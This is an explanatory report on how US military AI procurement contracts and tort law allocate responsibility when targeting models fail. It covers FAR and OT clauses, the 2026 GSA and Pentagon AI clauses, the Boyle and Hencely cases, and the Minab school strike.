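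If the command went back to version 7, it would miss about eight more launchers in every hundred, and any of those may fire on its troops. The commander should judge how many missed launchers to accept to avoid wrongly targeting one truck, because the commander knows whether rocket attacks are likely tonight and whether other sensors could find the launchers.

The director might reasonably accept the recommendation in full, or keep version 8 and require a second sensor to confirm every launcher it reports at night. The director should record either decision on the same page, with a reason and a signature. Meanwhile, the integrator's engineer can test the compression theory by running version 8 on uncompressed video. If the false labels disappear, the model was not the cause, and the command can fix the video feed and bring version 8 back within days.

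## How procurement contracts assign responsibility for failures

If version 8 of the launcher-spotting model had led to a strike on an ordinary truck, the command would have wanted a working model by nightfall and somebody to pay for the damage. A contract can provide for both, but most standard clauses were written when the military bought products that did not change after delivery.

The department can buy a model under a FAR contract, an other transaction agreement (OT) or a commercial licence supplied through an integrator. These arrangements often overlap, since an integrator may hold a FAR contract or an OT and attach the developer's licence to it.

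The FAR clauses are changing. Pentagon contracting officers began using a rewritten first part of the FAR on February 1, 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1*. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* describes formal proposals to revise the rules on ending contracts. A contract normally keeps the clauses its parties signed, so the older versions will govern many systems for years.

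### When the product changes after delivery

A specification describes what the government is paying for, and a failure is a breach only if the product departs from that description. Some specifications prescribe how to build the product, and others set a result the contractor must achieve. Since *United States v. Spearin*, a 1918 Supreme Court case about a dry dock, the government has generally been responsible for defects in designs it dictates, while a contractor that promises a result is responsible for achieving it.

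Nobody can specify the design of a model's learned behavior in detail, so an AI contract has to specify results. A requirement for "automated vehicle detection" is too vague, because the developer could say that a model that gets 15 percent of its labels wrong still detects vehicles. A useful term would allow the model to mislabel at most 4 percent of ordinary trucks in infrared video, measured on clips the government chooses. In McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field*, a guide for contractors, the lawyer Philip Lee expects AI vendors to negotiate service-level agreements that cover error rates, availability and known limitations.

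A specification can also create faults. If the Pentagon asks for a model that seldom refuses, and the retrained model guesses more often when it should admit uncertainty, the developer may blame the request. That defence is doubtful, because the Pentagon specified only a result and the developer chose how to achieve it. The parties could avoid this dispute by also setting a limit on wrong answers.

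Acceptance is the government's formal agreement that a delivery meets the contract. Under the standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except for latent defects (those a reasonable inspection would not have found), fraud, and gross mistakes amounting to fraud. The clause works well for a truck with a cracked axle, but it is harder to apply to an AI model because the model or the equipment it works with may change after acceptance. If officials tested and approved an updated model, as they did with updates to Claude Gov, the developer can argue that they accepted its faults too. If the errors began when a drone got a new camera, the developer can argue that there was no defect at acceptance.

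The FAR's standard terms for commercial products let the government demand repair or replacement after acceptance, but only within a reasonable time and before the item's condition changes substantially. A developer that has since released a newer version might argue that the item has changed, though a court could well respond that the developer made the change itself.

A warranty is a promise about how the product will perform. The FAR's commercial terms include a warranty that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract, but software companies usually disclaim such promises. *A New Path Forward* (Beutel, 2025) reproduces Amazon Web Services terms under which the company offers the service "as is" and does not promise that it will be free of errors. Beutel thinks cloud delivery makes the problem harder, because US warranty law developed around goods, and courts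 judge services by looser standards such as skill and diligence.

A warranty usually requires the supplier to repair a fault, but a developer that has to train a new version to correct the fault might be unable to do so within days. A better warranty would require the developer to keep the previous version available and help restore it within hours. It would also have to cover every version supplied during the contract, or the warranty could expire with the first update.

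Under the FAR's standard changes clause, a contracting officer can order a change within the general scope of the contract, and the contractor must carry it out while the parties negotiate any price adjustment. Under the commercial terms, both sides must agree to a change. Neither clause deals adequately with a developer that changes its own model. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) asks whether retraining after an award is a modification outside the contract's scope or acceptable software maintenance, which the standard clauses do not settle. The article recommends that contractors record each version and the reasons for retraining, so they can later show that an update did not reduce the performance they had promised.

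Duties to report incidents mostly concern data security. A standard defense clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects protected defense information or the systems that hold it. A model can start misidentifying trucks as launchers without a cyber incident, so the contract needs another clause that requires the developer to report such faults and sets a deadline for doing so.

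The False Claims Act partly fills this gap. It penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money, with damages of up to three times the government's loss. According to the National Law Review article, a contractor can face such a case for overstating a model's accuracy, implying that it was validated in conditions where it wasn't, or hiding known limitations. The law strongly deters companies from lying about test results but does much less about those that never ran the tests.

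Termination is the last resort. Under the FAR, the government may end a contract for its own convenience, in which case it normally pays for work already done. It may also terminate for default when the contractor fails to perform, and can then often charge the contractor the extra cost of buying a replacement. But termination leaves the command without the system, and replacing a model on classified networks can take months, as the removal of Claude showed. In most failures, the right to suspend one function while keeping the rest would be more useful than termination.

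### Protections that move losses to the government

A contract may limit what a supplier has to pay for breaking a promise. In the Amazon terms Beutel reproduces, neither side owes the other for indirect losses, and a cap tied to the customer's payments limits total liability. This cap depends on the price of the service, not the harm a failure might cause, so it can be low even when an inexpensive model helps to aim a very expensive missile.

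The FAR limits contractors' liability for high-value items, which normally cost more than $100,000 each and must be designated by the contracting officer. Aircraft, missiles, ships and computer systems can all qualify. Under the long-standing clause, the contractor does not pay for loss of or damage to government property, including the item itself, that happens after acceptance and results from a defect in the item. The contractor must still meet its other obligations to correct the defect. If correction is no longer feasible or wanted, the contractor normally owes what it would have cost before the accident, or some other fair relief.

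This makes sense because the government can absorb the occasional loss more cheaply than hundreds of suppliers can insure against it. If the maker of a $2,000 valve had to insure against losing a $100 million aircraft, it would add the premium to the price of the valve.

The protection has exceptions. The contractor must pay to the extent that it is insured for such losses, and it loses the protection if the defect, or the government's acceptance of it, results from willful misconduct or bad faith by its managerial personnel. If an engineer knew that version 8 was worse at night but no senior manager did, the engineer's knowledge might not be enough to remove the protection. A company therefore has a financial reason to keep such news from senior managers, even though its customer needs them to hear it.

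The clause is also hard to apply to a model because the protection starts at acceptance. For a subscription that changes every few weeks, the contract should define when acceptance occurs. The FAR's commercial terms have a simpler rule. Unless an express warranty provides otherwise, the contractor is not liable for consequential damages from defects in accepted items. These are the knock-on losses from a fault, such as a vehicle destroyed because of a wrong label.

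Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows a much broader shift of losses to the government. It lets authorized agencies make or amend contracts outside the normal legal limits when that would help national defense, including by promising to indemnify a contractor against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks. Agencies have used this power for contracts involving nuclear propulsion, missile fuel and anthrax vaccine.

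The contractor must request the indemnity, describe the risk and disclose its insurance. A department secretary must approve the request, and the contract must define the risk. The government then covers losses from that risk that exceed the contractor's insurance, including third-party claims for death, injury or property damage, and this coverage may be uncapped. With the contracting officer's approval, the contractor can extend the indemnity to a subcontractor, such as a developer working under an integrator.

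Companies cannot assume they have this protection. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court found no implied promise by the government to reimburse manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange for settling veterans' claims. A developer also cannot get this protection through its standard licence. Many commercial licences require the customer to cover the vendor's losses, but a standard FAR clause makes such terms unenforceable against the government because federal agencies generally cannot make open-ended promises to pay money that Congress has not provided.

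AI that picks targets may or may not qualify for indemnity. A developer could argue that one wrong strike might cost more than any insurer would cover. An official could answer that the danger comes from the bomb and that commanders have always worked with imperfect intelligence. Coverage would also depend on how the indemnity defines the risk. An indemnity for "detonation of munitions" might not cover a claim that a wrong label caused the strike, while one for "errors in target identification" would cover the developer's most likely failure and weaken the developer's incentive to prevent it.

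### Remedies under a FAR contract, an OT and a licence

The Contract Disputes Act sets the procedure for most disputes under FAR contracts. The contractor submits a written claim to the contracting officer within six years, and must certify good faith for claims over $100,000. The officer, who works for the buyer, issues a decision. The contractor can appeal within 90 days to a board of contract appeals, or sue within 12 months in the Court of Federal Claims. Government claims for money from a contractor follow the same process, starting with the contracting officer's decision.

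The standard disputes clause requires the contractor to keep working until a dispute arising "under the contract" is resolved. This wording may leave room to stop work over a serious breach by the government. The Pentagon's rules call for a stricter version, which also covers disputes "relating to" the contract, in purchases such as aircraft, ships and missiles. A developer that stops supplying a model because it considers a use unsafe therefore risks termination for default, and may not learn for a year or more whether it was entitled to stop.

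Tillipman points out that the remedy is usually money. Neither the board nor the court will normally order the Pentagon to stop using a model, or order a developer to repair one. Money is adequate for a dispute about an unpaid invoice, but a targeting fault needs a remedy that takes effect the same day, so the parties have to write one into the contract.

Claims under the act also follow the chain of contracts. A developer that supplies its model through an integrator has no contract with the government, so it generally cannot bring a claim in its own name and needs the integrator to sponsor one. The government likewise has to claim against the integrator, which may then pursue the developer.

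Tillipman notes that the Pentagon's guide to other transaction (OT) agreements places them outside the Contract Disputes Act. The act covers procurement contracts, and an OT is by definition not one. The parties can copy the act's procedures into their agreement, including its deadlines for claims, but they don't have to. Under many OTs, a senior agency official decides disputes. A company that loses at that stage may be able to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, though it would have far fewer precedents to rely on than under a contract governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

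This freedom can suit AI well, because the parties to an OT can agree on an error limit for each function, a test for each update and a two-hour deadline for returning to the previous version without fitting these terms into clauses meant for hardware. But negotiators have to write all the terms themselves, sometimes in a hurry, as with OpenAI's February 2026 agreement.

When the government buys software under a commercial licence, it often starts from the vendor's terms. Beutel explains that Pentagon buyers are supposed to accept the licence the public gets, unless it conflicts with federal procurement law or fails to meet users' needs. He finds that officials reviewing these terms tend to look for illegal ones and spend less effort on getting useful ones. An agency may make a large software purchase every three to five years, while the vendor negotiates such deals every day.

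The integrator may promise the government a working platform while the developer promises the integrator almost nothing about the model. According to the National Law Review article, standard subcontract templates do not cover AI-specific ownership and data rights, and gaps in the negotiated terms usually favor the government. An integrator that wants the developer to share the cost of a bad update has to negotiate that before the update arrives.

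The table shows the usual position. Any of these contracts can depart from it.

| Clause | FAR contract | OT | Licence through an integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Government requirements bind the contractor | Negotiated; often goals for a prototype | Mostly the developer's product description |
| Acceptance | Final, with exceptions such as latent defects and fraud | Negotiated | Often no separate acceptance of each version |
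| Warranty | Standard or negotiated | Only if negotiated | Usually "as is" |
| Changes | Government can order some changes; commercial terms need agreement | Negotiated | Developer updates on its own schedule |
| Liability limit | Standard limits after acceptance | Negotiated | Often tied to fees paid |
| Incident reports | Cyber incidents within 72 hours; other faults if added | Negotiated | Developer's terms and the integrator's contract |
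| Termination | Government can end for convenience or default | Negotiated | Developer may also be able to suspend service |
| Disputes | Contract Disputes Act | Procedure written into the agreement | Commercial law between integrator and developer |

### An update that worsens target identification

Suppose the government pays an integrator $20 million a year for a targeting platform, and the integrator pays the developer $4 million of that for its model. An update raises the share of ordinary trucks labeled as launchers from 3 to 15 percent, and nobody notices for ten days. One strike destroys an unoccupied US Army radar truck worth $32 million. Another hits a civilian truck beside a warehouse and kills three people.

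Restoring and testing a sound version costs $2 million, and checking targets by hand in the meantime costs $6 million. The example values the civilian deaths and property losses at $10 million, though no figure really measures such a loss. The total is $50 million.

In this example, the specification in the FAR contract limits false labels to 4 percent, the warranty covers updates, and the contracting officer has designated the system a high-value item. Under the OT, the integrator has agreed to cover the first $10 million of the government's own losses. In both cases, the developer has promised the integrator the same 4 percent limit, with the developer's liability capped at one year's fees ($4 million). Under the commercial licence, the developer offers the model "as is" with the same liability cap, and the integrator has passed those terms on to the government.

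| Loss | FAR contract | OT | Licence through an integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound version, $2 million | Developer, through the integrator's warranty | Integrator and developer | Developer, if it chooses to |
| Checking by hand, $6 million | Disputed between government and integrator | Integrator and developer | Government |
| Army radar truck, $32 million | Government | Integrator and developer $2 million; government $30 million | Government |
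| Civilian deaths and property, $10 million | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| **Paid by the two companies** | **$2 million to $8 million** | **$10 million** | **$2 million at most** |
| **Paid by the government** | **$32 million to $38 million** | **$30 million** | **$38 million to $40 million** |

In the FAR case, the high-value clause makes the government bear the loss of the radar truck, even though the update violated the specification. It is less clear who bears the cost of checking by hand, because that cost isn't damage to property. The government could claim it as a loss from the breach, and the integrator would probably contest the claim. If the government won, the integrator would owe $8 million in all but could recover only $4 million from the developer.

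In the OT case the integrator pays $10 million and recovers the same $4 million, so it loses $6 million over a fault in a model it did not train. The OT looks best for the government here only because the example assumes a term generous to the government. If the agreement did not cover losses, the government would have to argue from general contract law that the integrator owed it compensation.

The cap makes no difference under the licence, because a cap limits what a company owes for a broken promise and the developer made no promise about accuracy. The developer would probably repair the model anyway to keep its customers, but the government could not require it to.

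In all three cases, the developer pays at most $4 million, or 8 percent of the total. It would pay even less under the FAR contract if the specification had asked only for "vehicle detection", because it would then be hard to call a higher error rate a breach.

The three contracts divide losses among the parties that signed them. The dead truck driver's family is not one of those parties, and nobody has agreed to bear its loss. The military may choose to pay the family, and a court might hold somebody liable, but the contracts don't provide for either. An indemnity under Public Law 85-804 would only reimburse the integrator or the developer for a claim that one of them had to pay, so the government would owe nothing under it if the family had no successful claim.

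### What the 2025 and 2026 AI clauses add

The federal government has started to write contract terms for AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies use, has gone furthest. The first draft of its AI clause, from March 2026, would have overridden vendors' safety policies. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for its AI supplier's compliance, although its only agreement with that supplier was a set of online terms it could not negotiate.

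GSA revised the draft in June, issued a final version on September 28 and put it into effect on October 19. The clause is a class deviation, a temporary departure from the agency's regulations that serves as policy while formal rulemaking follows. It covers GSA purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would not by itself govern an other transaction (OT) agreement that the Pentagon signs directly with a developer, but it is the most detailed template available.

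Several terms of the GSA's AI contracting clause deal with changes to the product. According to the table of deadlines in Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change such as replacing the model. If a developer announces that it will retire a version, the contractor must pass this on within five business days and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor.

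FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. The government can suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. The final version is therefore better suited to a fault that nobody yet understands.

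The clause also requires commercially reasonable means of human oversight and intervention. A system that works through several steps must give users a summary of the steps it recorded, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. That summary could help an investigator tell whether a bad answer came from the model or from a document it retrieved.

The GSA's AI contract clause is narrower on liability. The June draft required written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version caps what the contractor owes for decommissioning (removing the system) at 25 percent of the affected order, or $1 million on a $4 million order. The cap does not apply to damage that the model's errors cause before removal.

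The contractor also remains responsible for a model it may not control. The final clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explain. But it cannot force a developer to tell an integrator about a fault. The integrator has to negotiate a promise of disclosure in its own agreement with the developer, and a small integrator may have little bargaining power.

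The seven-day notice also has a gap, because it applies to changes that make the model worse. If a developer discovers that version 7 has always misread a certain kind of report, it may not have to give notice, since the model has not changed. None of the published summaries of the clause mentions a maximum error rate or a duty to keep an older version ready.

The White House's budget office had already issued a government-wide memorandum, M-26-04. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), orders agencies to write two principles into contracts for large language models. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" forbids developers from building in partisan judgments that are not apparent to the user. The memo carries out a July 2025 executive order on "woke AI"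 and will expire in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

Agencies must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, instructions for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They can also ask for more, such as details of training and test results. They should label the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Lee warns that violations could lead to claims for breach of contract and cases under the False Claims Act. The label would help a False Claims Act case but not decide it, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that courts must consider whether a requirement actually mattered to the government's decision to pay.

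The Pentagon issued its own templates on October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three attachments: a memo for choosing which documents to demand, standard wording for solicitations, and wording for the final contract. John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, said compliance with the White House's requirements was mandatory but let the military services and agencies tailor the language to each purchase.

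According to MeriTalk, the templates give a contractor 15 business days, or about three weeks, to respond to a written notice that an output appears to violate the principles. That is a reasonable time to investigate a complaint that a chatbot gives slanted answers about history. In the earlier example of version 8, however, about three wrongly labeled trucks reached the target list each night, so around 60 would have reached it before the contractor had to reply. The command could stop using the labels sooner, but other terms would have to give it the right to do so and require the developer to help.

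A program that mislabels a vehicle in video might not violate the principles in M-26-04, because they are written for language models and such a program usually isn't one. The memo extends its documentation requirements to some other generative AI where practicable, but a vehicle detector may only sort images into categories, and so may not be generative. The truth-seeking principle would apply much more clearly to a language model that invented a sentence in an intelligence summary.

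### Why political neutrality gets more attention than operational safety

M-26-04 and the Pentagon templates give officials a procedure for complaints about truthfulness and bias, a label that supports termination, and lists of evidence to request. They offer nothing as detailed for a model that identifies the wrong target. Even the red-teaming that M-26-04 suggests concerns "incidents of bias in generated output".

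Part of the explanation is that other policies are supposed to cover military safety. M-26-04 exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence, command of forces and weapons, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Vought instead refers readers to Pentagon policies such as Directive 3000.09. But Maven, which is almost certainly a national security system, is probably exempt from that directive too.

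Safety requirements are also harder to put in a template. The same neutrality clause can be used in contracts for a recruiting chatbot and a logistics assistant, but a limit on false labels makes sense only for a particular function, sensor and place, and someone has to choose the number. This difficulty explains the gap but doesn't fully excuse it, because the Pentagon could still provide a template with blanks for the function, the test and the maximum error rate.

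The administration's priorities probably explain more. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy redefined "responsible AI" as AI free of ideological tuning and of usage policies that limit lawful military work. According to Lee, it gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion in buying AI. The department's older principles, which Lee also lists, include testing systems for safety throughout their life cycles and being able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. The strategy set no comparable deadline for writing those principles into contracts.

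The added language on neutrality still does not set a clear standard. EPIC (2026) and three other advocacy groups told GSA that its June draft used terms such as "objectivity" without explaining how a developer should achieve or measure them. They warned that an administration could choose its own benchmarks and press developers to change their models for political reasons. Hickok (2026) objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Pentagon guidance uses broad language, which could lead officials to apply it unevenly and could deter smaller companies from bidding.

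GSA has since dropped most of the neutrality language from its clause. The final version requires only "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, but keeps the notice of degraded performance and the right to suspend. Three weeks after GSA released that version, the Pentagon published its templates, which kept both principles.

Because the services can tailor the templates, a program office buying a targeting model could already add an error limit for each function, a deadline in hours and a duty to keep the last sound version available. Developers would charge for those promises, and the department could get some idea from each company's price of how far it trusts its own model.

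## Legal liability when a military AI system harms people

The dead truck driver's family, or an American soldier injured by the same error, could seek compensation in court only through a tort claim, which is a suit over a civil wrong such as negligence or a defective product. US courts developed the rules for these claims in cases about helicopters, warships and prison interrogators, and no appeals court seems to have applied them yet to a trained model used in combat.

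### Four obstacles in a US court

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress consented broadly in the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946, which lets people recover for negligence by government employees much as they could from a private employer. But the act keeps the government's immunity for claims that arise in a foreign country and for "discretionary functions", which include policy judgments such as how much safety to trade for combat effectiveness. Suing the officer who approved a strike doesn't avoid these limits, because federal law generally makes the government the defendant when an employee was doing their job.

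The act also excludes claims that arise from "combatant activities" in time of war. This exception covers careless mistakes as well as deliberate acts. In *Koohi v. United States*, the Ninth Circuit (1992) held that it applies whether the military's missiles are "smart" or dumb, and whether or not a target "performs the function we believe it does". Under the court's test, a time of war requires significant armed conflict but not a declaration by Congress, so the 2026 war with Iran qualifies.

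Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), service members have also been unable to sue the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) for injuries connected with their service, even in peacetime. A soldier hit by friendly fire after a model mislabels a vehicle may receive disability benefits but cannot sue the Army.

The Federal Tort Claims Act's definition of a federal agency excludes contractors, so a private developer or integrator does not automatically share the government's immunity. The company's main protection is the government contractor defense, which the U.S. Supreme Court established in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988).

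### The *Boyle* test applied to a trained model

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000. The Supreme Court set aside an appeals court ruling for the manufacturer and asked that court to clarify its reasoning, but endorsed the defense by five votes to four. If contractors had to pay for designs the government chose, the majority reasoned, they would raise their prices, and the government would end up paying for decisions that its own immunity protects. A contractor therefore escapes liability under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

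- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers in using the equipment that it knew about and the government did not.

Most AI contracts would not easily meet the first condition. The majority gave the example of a government order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The maker could add a safety feature required by state law without breaking the contract, so the defense would not normally apply. A contract for "vehicle detection" looks similar, because the Pentagon asks for a result and the developer decides how to train the model. The majority also thought that an official who orders a stock helicopter by model number has made no decision about its hatch. Similarly, a department that licenses a commercial model probably hasn't decided how the model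 should handle infrared video.

The condition is meant to ensure that an official considered the feature in question. The model's weights are poor evidence of that, even if the developer calls them a very precise specification, because no official can find a fault by reading billions of numbers. A test report is better evidence. If a contracting officer reads that version 8 mislabels 15 percent of trucks at night and approves it anyway, the government has made a judgment about that fault. In a 1993 case about replacement parts for a military aircraft, Judge Jon Newman of the Second Circuit reasoned similarly that reordering a product while knowing of its defect can count as approving it.

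Justice William Brennan warned in dissent that approval might mean "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect. The Fifth Circuit held a year later that a rubber stamp is not enough. The concern is greater for AI, because an official with a small staff may approve a new version every few weeks.

Conformity is easier to judge when the contract contains a number. If the contract limits false labels to 4 percent, version 7 conforms, with a rate of 3 percent, and version 8 does not. Version 7 will still mislabel some trucks, but a single wrong label doesn't show that it broke the specification. A vaguer requirement would be easier to meet but would do less to satisfy the first condition, so a developer cannot improve its legal position simply by making vague promises.

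The Supreme Court added the third condition because a company might otherwise gain by hiding a danger, since it could lose the contract by telling officials and would face no liability for staying silent. Recorded safety advice can therefore help protect a developer from having to pay damages. If version 8 leads to a death and the case reaches trial five years later, the developer has to show what it knew, what it told the government and when. A dated note that names the version and gives the error rate can show this, whereas an engineer's memory of a conversation may not convince a jury. A general statement that the model "may make mistakes" probably would not cover a specific fault that the company had already measured.

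A warning also helps with the first condition, since an official who approves a system after reading about a fault has clearly considered that fault. But the official needs the right authority. The operations director who kept version 8 in use with a second sensor could not normally change the contract's 4 percent limit; only a contracting officer could. Without that change, the product would still not conform to the contract, even if the developer's warning was perfect.

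The same note could hurt the company if the defense fails, because it would prove that the company knew about the fault. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the company say nothing, but only if nobody is likely to find the test results. The other side in a lawsuit can demand those results, and a company that knew about the fault and said nothing loses the defense.

The test requires a supplier to warn only of dangers it actually knew about, so a developer that never tests its model on night video has nothing to warn about. Brennan objected that a contractor could invoke the defense however obvious the defect was, "so long as the contractor missed it". An alternative test from another appeals court would have protected a company only if it had little part in the design, or had warned officials of the risks and told them of alternatives. The majority rejected that test partly because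 it would discourage contractors from helping with design.

If a developer cannot use the defense, the injured person must still prove, to win the case, that the model was defective or the company was careless, and that the defect or carelessness caused the harm.

### The Vincennes and Abu Ghraib

*Koohi* is the nearest precedent for AI that helps choose targets. On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computerized air defense system, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

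Relatives of some of the victims sued the government for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defective design. The Ninth Circuit dismissed both claims. It accepted that the companies had no immunity of their own, but held that the combatant activities exception barred the claims against them. It reasoned mainly that "no duty of reasonable care is owed to those against whom force is directed" in authorized military action, so it never considered whether a better display would have prevented the mistake. A court might have to answer the same question about AI if a model's uncertainty appears in a form that a hurried operator overlooks.

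The D.C. Circuit's *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009) extended this protection from products to services. Iraqis sued two companies that had supplied interpreters and interrogators to the US military at the Abu Ghraib prison. The majority ordered the remaining claims dismissed because the companies' employees had been integrated into combatant activities under military command. A lower court had let the case against one company, CACI, continue, partly because CACI could still give its employees "advice and feedback". The D.C. Circuit thought this did not meaningfully affect the military's control. On that reasoning, a developer could have placed engineers with a combat command and kept advising those engineers without losing its protection.

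Judge Merrick Garland dissented, noting that the plaintiffs did not claim the military had authorized the abuse, and that no executive branch official had defended it. The Army had already paid one plaintiff, Haidar Saleh, $5,000 under the Foreign Claims Act, although its investigators believed nobody had interrogated or abused him. That law does not cover harm from combat, so it would not help the victims of a mistaken airstrike.

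### What *Hencely* changed

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the broad rule of *Saleh* in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killed five people there in a suicide bombing, using a bomb he had made with tools from his workplace. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise Nayeb as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when he confronted Nayeb, sued Fluor under South Carolina law. Lower courts had dismissed the case because it arose from combatant activities.

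On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the suit go ahead. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing the injured person is suing over. The government had told Fluor to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the air conditioner contract, a comparison he took from Garland's dissent. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone Are Not Preempted* concludes that the ruling also ended similar tests in other circuits, including the D.C. Circuit's.

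In 1993 a federal court in California dismissed a suit by the families of Marines killed by friendly fire in the Gulf War, who blamed a faulty Maverick missile fired by an American aircraft. After *Hencely*, a missile maker that departed from its specifications could not use the battlefield setting alone as a defense. The same would apply to the developer of version 8, which exceeded its limit on false labels.

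A developer still has a good argument against liability if a person approved the target. The majority assumed that federal law might override state law where "the challenged action can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". Choosing to strike is the clearest example. The operator's approval therefore protects the developer in court, even if it took only a few seconds. An injured soldier would have to show that the complaint was about the false label, which no one in the military had ordered, and not about the decision to fire.

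Foreign victims gain less from *Hencely*. The plaintiff was an American soldier, so the Court did not have to decide whether anyone owes a duty of care to the people US forces attack. The decision weakens *Koohi* as authority for protecting every weapons maker, but *Koohi*'s statement about duty may survive. The victims might also have to rely on foreign law, since many US states apply the law of the place where the injury happened.

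Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that such suits would lead to demands for secret documents and testimony from commanders. He also pointed to a South Carolina rule that could make Fluor pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military was partly at fault, because Hencely cannot sue the military. An AI developer might likewise have to pay full damages for a death caused more by the government's outdated data than by the developer's model. This seems unfair to the company, but if it paid only its own share, victims would go uncompensated for the government's share.

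VFW (2026), a veterans' organization, welcomed the ruling, saying it restored a way for injured service members to seek accountability. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider their prices and the risks they accept. Some will presumably ask for an indemnity.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iran puts the death toll at 168. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and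 separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch. The school also had its own website, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

These facts are well established. The evidence that US forces fired the missiles is also strong, although the Trump administration has not publicly accepted responsibility.

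The explanation of how the school became a target comes mainly from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, whose report is not public. They told Bloomberg that the military's database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. The site entered Maven with its old classification and was among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff did in minutes much of the work that once took hours. US Central Command had cut its civilian protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

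The officials also said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data the military puts into Maven or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. Both sides have an interest in who is blamed, and officials who blame the software draw attention away from the people who used it.

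No public evidence shows that AI chose the school on its own. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says people make the final decisions on what to strike. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed people for leaving old data in the system. The same article says that Maven used Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes, but it doesn't show that Claude did either for this target. Dario Amodei has said he does not know whether Claude played a part.

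The table applies the US rules to the people and companies involved.

| Possible defendant | Main rule | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| US government | FTCA | Immune, because the claim arises from combat and from a foreign country |
| Officers who prepared or approved the target | The government replaces them as defendant | No damages; military discipline is possible |
| Maker of the missiles | *Boyle* | Probably no claim, since the missiles seem to have hit where the military aimed them |
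| Palantir | *Boyle* and *Hencely* | Open in principle, but the families would have to prove a fault and a duty of care |
| Anthropic | *Boyle* and *Hencely* | Weaker still, without evidence that Claude affected this target |

*Feres* does not arise because the victims were not US service members.

The families' best argument against Palantir would be failure to warn. People familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often come to expect more of a tool than the contract promises. Palantir's employees include former senior officers who work at Central Command's headquarters. If some of them knew that staff were relying on Maven to catch stale records and that it did not do so, the company would have known of the danger, and a one-page warning that Maven does not check the age of a record would have helped Palantir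 in court. No public evidence shows that Palantir's employees knew this or gave such a warning.

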